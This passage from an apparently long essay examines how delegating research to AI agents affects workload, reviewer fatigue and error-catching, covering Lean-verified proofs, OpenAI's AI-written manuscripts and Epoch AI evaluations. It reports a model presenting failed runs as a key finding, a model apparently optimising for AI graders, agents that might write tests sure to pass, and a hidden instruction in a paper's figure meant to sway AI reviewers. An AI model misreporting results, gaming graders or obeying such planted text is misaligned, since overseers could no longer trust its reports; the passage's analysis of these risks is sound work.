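But people revert only the mistakes they notice. If they check less, they notice fewer, so a low revert rate can come from good code or from poor checking. The comparison would also miss a general decline in standards, because an engineer in a hurry may be careless with both the agent's code and her own. Deletion is also a poor measure of the quality of research code, because a researcher may delete a script after one experiment whether or not it was correct.

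The number of mistakes can also grow while the error rate stays the same. If 2% of commits contain a serious mistake, an engineer who makes 10 commits a week introduces one about every five weeks. At 51 commits a week, she introduces about one a week, so her colleagues have five times as many to catch.

### Longer hours and "brain fry"

In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Ranganathan and Ye (2026), of the University of California, Berkeley, followed people's working days more closely. They studied an American technology company of about 200 people from April to December 2025. They observed staff on site two days a week and conducted about forty interviews with people in engineering, product, design and operations, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*.

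Employees with AI tools worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks, and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Some wrote code by hand while an AI tool produced an alternative version. Others ran several agents at once, or revived long-postponed tasks that an AI tool could do in the background. They did this partly because they felt they had a "partner". Simon Willison, a software developer, recognised the pattern and called the boost to his own productivity "exhausting" (Willison, 2026).

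The study is good evidence of how delegation can lengthen a working day, because the researchers saw it happen. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because they studied one company, apparently without a comparison group, and described the research as still in progress. The warning in the Harvard Business Review article is that the extra work can lead to fatigue, burnout and weaker decisions, which is a more cautious claim than saying it did.

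A month later, the same magazine published *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp et al., 2026). The team, from the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time American employees of large companies. They defined brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". People who had experienced it described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions.

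Of the respondents who used AI, 14% said they had experienced brain fry. The figure was 18% in software engineering and 26% in marketing, according to ITPro. Respondents whose work required a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to the Particle.news summary, *Harvard Study Finds 'AI Brain Fry' Affecting 14% of Heavy AI Users*.

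These differences are modest, and even among software engineers, fewer than one in five reported the condition. The survey also relied on people's own explanations for their fatigue, and they may have blamed AI agents for tiredness caused by poor sleep or a hard month at work, or the reverse. People with demanding jobs may also oversee more AI tools, so the survey can't establish that oversight caused the extra fatigue.

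Not every use of AI is tiring. Bedard and colleagues found that some patterns of use were associated with less burnout. Burnout and fatigue are different conditions, so an agent that takes over dull paperwork might make a job more bearable over several months, even if supervising four agents for an afternoon still gives its user a headache.

Early adopters and the workers most excited about AI were most at risk of brain fry, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). This complicates the claim that tiredness makes researchers enthusiastic about automation. Enthusiasm may come first and lead people to run more agents, which then tires them out. A survey of lab staff might therefore find that the most enthusiastic delegators were also the most exhausted, even if exhaustion had not caused their enthusiasm.

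### The workload loop

If tired people also delegate more, delegation could keep producing the conditions that make it attractive. The loop would have four steps.

1. **Delegation raises output.** This step has the best data. Anthropic's engineers produced more code after adopting agents, and the social scientists in the randomised trial started more projects.
2. **More output needs more checking.** The reading estimates support this, but they give the time that full reading would take, not the time anyone spends on it.
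3. **Checking tires people.** The brain-fry survey links oversight to fatigue among office workers. It doesn't establish the cause, and it didn't focus on AI researchers.
4. **Tired people delegate more.** The experiments on mental effort make this plausible, but none of them offered tired participants an agent.

No published study appears to have followed the same people through all four steps, so the loop as a whole is conjecture. To illustrate how it might work with invented numbers, suppose a researcher needs 8 hours to do a task herself, or 4 hours to delegate it (1 to explain it and 3 to check the result). In a 40-hour week she can do five tasks herself.

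If she delegates the same five tasks, her workload halves to 20 hours. If she or her manager raises the number to ten, she is back at 40 hours, 30 of them spent checking. At twelve tasks she needs 48 hours. She can either work the extra day or stop at 40 hours, with nine reports fully checked and three unchecked.

The loop could stop there without anyone fixing it. If the researcher gives up checking altogether, each task takes her 1 hour instead of 4, so twelve tasks take only 12 hours. Delegation would then bring the relief she hoped for, but only because she had stopped doing the checks that protect her colleagues from errors.

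Fatigue might also turn people against agents. Several participants in the brain-fry study had to get up and leave their computers, according to quotations published by Big Medium, and the condition was associated with a stronger intention to quit. A researcher worn out by a dozen agents may not want another, and may prefer to spend an afternoon writing her own code without interruptions.

### What would break it

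The simplest way to break the loop is to start fewer tasks. With the numbers above, a researcher who delegated seven tasks a week and checked every result would spend 28 hours on them and still finish two more than they could alone. In the brain-fry survey, people felt more productive with each added tool up to three, and less productive beyond that. A tool isn't the same as an agent, so labs can't simply adopt three as their limit, but the finding suggests that there is one. Ranganathan and Ye recommend that companies adopt an "AI practice" that includes deliberate pauses and doing work in sequence instead of all at once.

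A limit on tasks would be hard to keep in a company that ranks its staff by token use or by how much code their agents write. Meta's performance metrics for engineers include the number of AI-generated lines of code, according to the article quoted in beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026).

Faster checks would help too. An agent could deliver each result with a list of any data it left out and a single command that reruns the main analysis. Some Anthropic staff have already built an agent that sorts other agents' requests by urgency, which should at least separate the trivial requests from the urgent ones. If better reports cut each check from 3 hours to 1, and each task still took the researcher an hour of other work, ten delegated tasks would take her 20 hours instead of 40. But she could then start twenty tasks and be just as busy as before, so faster checks reduce her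 workload only if she doesn't fill all the time they save with new tasks.

The third way is to use the time saved to rest. A researcher who kept to her original five tasks and checked them all would have half the week free. Few people in these studies seem to have done this, and the employees Ranganathan and Ye studied often took on extra work unasked, so telling researchers they may rest would probably not be enough. A manager could help by keeping the workload and release date the same when a faster model arrives.

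## What slips through when AI-generated research is checked in a hurry?

When agents produce more than people have time to read, the harm from a rushed check depends on the kind of research. A computer can confirm some mathematical proofs without anyone reading them. A proof written in ordinary prose needs an expert to follow every step, and an experiment may need another run. Whether a research question was worth asking may not become clear for years. Each of these is harder to verify than the last, and a tired or hurried reviewer is more likely to miss something.

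### Proofs that a computer can check

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Someone who read one line a second without stopping would need more than six months to finish it, but Lean's users certified it as correct within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they confirmed:

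1. **The statement is right.** The hypothesis was already written out in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted the wording.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it, and all got the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib and found an exact match.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

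Only the first of these depends on people reading carefully, and they did that reading before the proof existed. The rest depend on programs, which an exhausted volunteer could start as well as a rested one. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors, and that one independently written checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

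Langley (2026) writes in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, in principle only the existence of a valid proof matters. Writing machine-checked proofs used to be too laborious for most purposes. Langley recalls that the team behind the seL4 operating system kernel spent about ten times as long on its proof as on design and implementation. AI models now do much of that work. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can use to verify their own papers.

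The checking program could itself be faulty. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, acknowledges that AI agents are very good at finding flaws in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. Lean therefore now comes with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them and, under close human supervision, proved it consistent relative to set theory. Anyone uneasy about relying on Claude to check Claude's work can also use the other kernels, since a false proof would then have to pass all of them.

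A careless reader can still misread the statement being proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A Lean expert would probably notice within seconds, and in this case no proof would compile. A statement that is true but not the one intended is more dangerous, because an agent can prove it and Lean will accept the proof.

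Some statements are also much longer. The AI company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. A person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure that Axiom's statement is the right one. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

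### Manuscripts that someone has to read

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts with results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given an unreleased model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). About 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI warned that results without it might contain errors, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026).

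OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error a day after releasing 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspects people will find more errors.

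Readers had only had a day to look when three of some 400 manuscripts without code were withdrawn, so the small number of withdrawals doesn't show that errors are rare. If an expert needed two days for each manuscript, reading all 400 would take 800 working days, or more than three years. OpenAI estimates that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. A model can therefore produce a proof much faster than a person can check it, even if the person is rested and in no hurry.

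The Lean code is not a complete safeguard either. Xena counted 290 results with code and found that in around 38 of them, or about one in eight, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a hurried reader who saw a Lean file beside a paper could assume that it did.

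The blog's author had the impression that OpenAI published before some of the Lean proofs were finished. That suggests haste, but it doesn't show that anyone there was tired or that more time would have revealed the sign error.

People also miss errors that are easy to check. A reader can look up a reference in about a minute, yet papers that cite nonexistent work are becoming more common. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes how Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. They found fabricated references in about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026, compared with one in 2,828 from 2023. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread, though the audit can't prove that a model invented any particular reference.

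In one case, the editors of an education journal published an editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references were wrong or nonexistent. Checking them all would have taken perhaps half an hour, but quick checks help only if a person or program does them. These papers were in medicine and education, so they are weak evidence about AI labs, but a researcher at a lab who skips the quick checks would have the same problem.

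### Experiments that run correctly and mean something else

Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work and grades them as it would an employee. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

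This is harder to catch than a sign error, because every number in such a report can be accurate. The code ran, and 22% of the runs did fail. A reviewer would have to wonder why so many answers were missing and then open a few transcripts. If she had been hoping for a striking result, she might take the failures as good news and stop there.

The best models in that October test met 65% of Epoch AI's criteria on average. Hong and colleagues count such work as a failure because a person still has to find and fix each mistake. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI repeated the evaluation in November with six newer models, none met its employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

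Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. A lab that used benchmarks to decide how closely to check each model would therefore have checked both equally, even though one needed more correction.

Some tasks need less checking than before. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. A researcher may be right to check such charts only briefly.

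### How much do people change?

The most direct figures on what people do with AI output come from ordinary workplaces. For Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed American adults in July. Respondents said they used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. They used just 6% with no changes, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%.

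How much a researcher edits an AI-generated report doesn't show how carefully they checked it. One researcher might spend three hours rerunning an agent's analysis, find that it was right, and change one word in the report. Another might rewrite every paragraph to suit her style without opening the data. A survey of edits would record only that the second researcher revised more.

The survey found no consistent relationship between how much people edited and whether they saved time. It covered common office tasks, such as analysing data and maintaining records, and relied on workers' own accounts, so it can't show how carefully AI researchers check AI-generated research.

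### Choosing what to investigate

A badly chosen research question is the hardest kind of mistake to detect, because an agent can answer it correctly. If a team asks agents for 40 variations on a training method that will never work on large models, every result may be accurate and every check may pass, but the team has still wasted a month. Nathan Lambert described losing some of his ability to spot such dead ends as his burnout deepened, which error logs would not have shown.

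*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers had judged with strong confidence. It estimates that human researchers agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%.

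Even that modest lead over chance may be partly luck. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score 60% or more about one time in 25, and Fable 5 was the best of several models. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

TASTE measures agreement with people, so a model whose judgement was better than theirs would also score badly. Baig and colleagues used human opinion because nobody has an answer key for comparing proposals. They chose cases on which people agreed, so two researchers would probably agree less often about an ordinary pair of proposals. If even rested experts disagree, a lab can't tell from one bad choice that the person who made it was tired.

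Models have done better on other tests. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat the expert baseline at choosing and interpreting experiments for a fixed problem. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write more than 90,000 proposals based on research available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This test penalises good ideas that nobody published, so it may underrate the models. The four tests suggest that models are more dependable when a person has already chosen the question.

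frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, draws a practical conclusion from a similar distinction. Safety researchers could delegate tasks whose success anyone can measure with a number, even to models they don't trust, and use the time to decide which numbers matter. That would be a good trade if researchers really spent the time that way, but the evidence on delegation and workload suggests that many would start more tasks instead.

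### Can AI reviewers relieve people?

A lab with exhausted reviewers could have a second model review the first one's work, but AI reviewers seem least reliable where people would most like help. The Lean kernel already does the tedious part of checking a Lean proof. Nothing comparable exists to correct a model's judgement about whether an experiment's set-up is misleading or which of two research programmes to choose.

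In Epoch AI's November evaluation, models also rated their own output above better human work. A model that relies on its first attempt and then overrates the result is a poor reviewer of its own work. A model from another company might be less biased, but it could still make the same mistake of treating 22% of failed runs as a discovery.

Agents may also learn what earns approval from AI reviewers. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly". This is one commentator's impression. If it is right, an AI reviewer's approval would be weaker evidence that such a model's research is sound, because the report would look good to the reviewer either way.

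People have already tried to manipulate AI reviewers. Retraction Watch describes a paper in which someone had hidden an instruction in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colours of the graph. It told any AI model reading the paper to write "a balanced but ultimately good review". The trick would not have worked on a human reviewer, even a tired one. The publisher later retracted the paper.

The mathematics project Tau Ceti divides its work so that relying on AI reviewers is safer. According to Lean's website, people decide what the project should prove, AI models write and review the code, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs. An AI reviewer might miss a clumsy or wrong definition, but the kernel would still reject an invalid proof. AI labs have no equivalent check for most of their experiments, so a person needs to check the AI reviewer's work.

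### A reviewer with 20 hours

Nobody appears to have counted the errors that reviewers at AI labs miss in agents' reports, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reviewer has 20 hours a week to check the 10 results her team's agents produce, so she spends two hours on each. If 10% of the results are flawed and she catches 80% of the flaws, she misses one flawed result every five weeks on average.

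Her team then gets faster agents, which produce 60 results a week. She now has 20 minutes for each and catches only 40% of the flaws, so 3.6 of the six flawed results pass. That is 18 times as many as before, because there are six times as many results and she is three times as likely to miss each flaw.

Better agents would solve just part of the problem. If only 2% of the 60 results are flawed and hurried checks miss 60% of those, 0.72 flawed results still pass, more than three times the original 0.2. To get back to 0.2, the flaw rate would have to fall to 0.2 ÷ (60 × 0.6), or about 0.56%.

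The reviewer would also have difficulty finding out whether the agents had become that reliable. To be 95% confident that the flaw rate was below 0.56%, she would have to check about 540 results without finding a flaw. At two hours each, the checks would take 1,080 hours, more than a year of her reviewing time. Even then, she would have to allow for the fifth of flaws she misses in a full check.

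The extra output may still be worth having. Of the 60 results, 54 are sound, compared with 9 of the original 10. Each week the team gains 45 sound results and lets through 3.4 more flawed ones, so it benefits overall unless a flawed result does more harm than about 13 sound ones do good. A wrong result about plotting code probably does less harm than that, but a wrong safety result that persuades a company to release a model could easily do more.

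Several changes to the reviewer's week would alter the sum, assuming in each case that 10% of results are flawed and that she catches 60% of flaws when she spends an hour on a result.

| The reviewer's week | Flawed results that pass |
|---|---|
| 10 results, two hours each | 0.2 |
| 20 results, one hour each | 0.8 |
| 60 results, 20 minutes each | 3.6 |
| 60 results, after an AI reviewer has read them | 2.4 to 3.6 |
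| 60 results, with two hours for each of the ten riskiest | 2.8 to 5.2 |
| 60 results, of which a computer can check 48 | 0.48 to 1.08 |

**Limiting output** is the most dependable change, and it needs no new tools. At 20 results a week, the team still gets twice its original output, and 0.8 flawed results pass instead of 3.6. But it also gets 36 fewer sound results a week than at 60, which a team racing a rival may not accept.

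Suppose an AI reviewer first catches a third of the flawed results, about the share of past bugs that Anthropic's automated code reviewer would have caught. Four of the six flawed results then reach the person, and if she catches 40% of those, 2.4 pass. But if the AI reviewer finds only flaws that she would have found anyway, 3.6 pass, the same as without it. The same number pass if she relaxes because something has already read the results, and her catch rate on the remaining flaws falls to 10%.

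The reviewer could spend two hours on each of the ten results she considers riskiest and accept the other 50 unread. If those ten contain only one of the six flaws, 5.2 flaws pass, which is worse than skimming everything. If they contain four, 2.8 pass. This approach lets fewer flaws through than skimming only if she can predict where more than half of them are.

She might instead choose the ten by how much harm an error would do. If flaws are no more common in those ten than elsewhere, skimming them would let through 0.6 dangerous flaws a week, while checking them carefully would let through 0.2. The total missed rises to 5.2, but most of the extra flaws are in work where they matter little. One way to choose, suggested by OpenAI's sign error, is to start with results that other results depend on.

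She should also set aside an hour or two to check results picked at random. Otherwise she would never learn that a kind of task she considered safe had started to go wrong.

Suppose a computer can check 48 of the 60 results and catches every flaw in them. The reviewer spends ten minutes on each, eight hours in total, checking that the computer tested the right claim. That leaves her an hour for each of the other 12, and 0.48 flawed results pass. Now suppose one in eight of the automatic checks tested the wrong claim, the share in OpenAI's Lean code going by Xena's count, and she doesn't notice. Six more results then go effectively unchecked, and the total rises to 1.08, still less than a third of 3.6.

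Few experiments on AI models can be checked with a proof in Lean, but simpler automatic tests would work for many. A program can confirm that both models answered the same questions, that every reference exists, and that the number of runs matches the plan. A rule that stopped any report with more than 5% of its answers missing would have caught GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the token limit. The reviewer would still need time to judge whether the experiment was worth running, because no such program can do that.

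Writing the tests in a rush could make things worse. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are deeply concerned by calls to put all of mathematics into computer-checkable form as quickly as possible. They think doing this badly is more likely to cause lasting damage than merely to waste resources. At a lab, an agent that wrote the tests for its own experiment might write ones it was sure to pass. A person could instead write tests once for each common kind of experiment, in a quiet month, and they would work just as well in the last week before a release.
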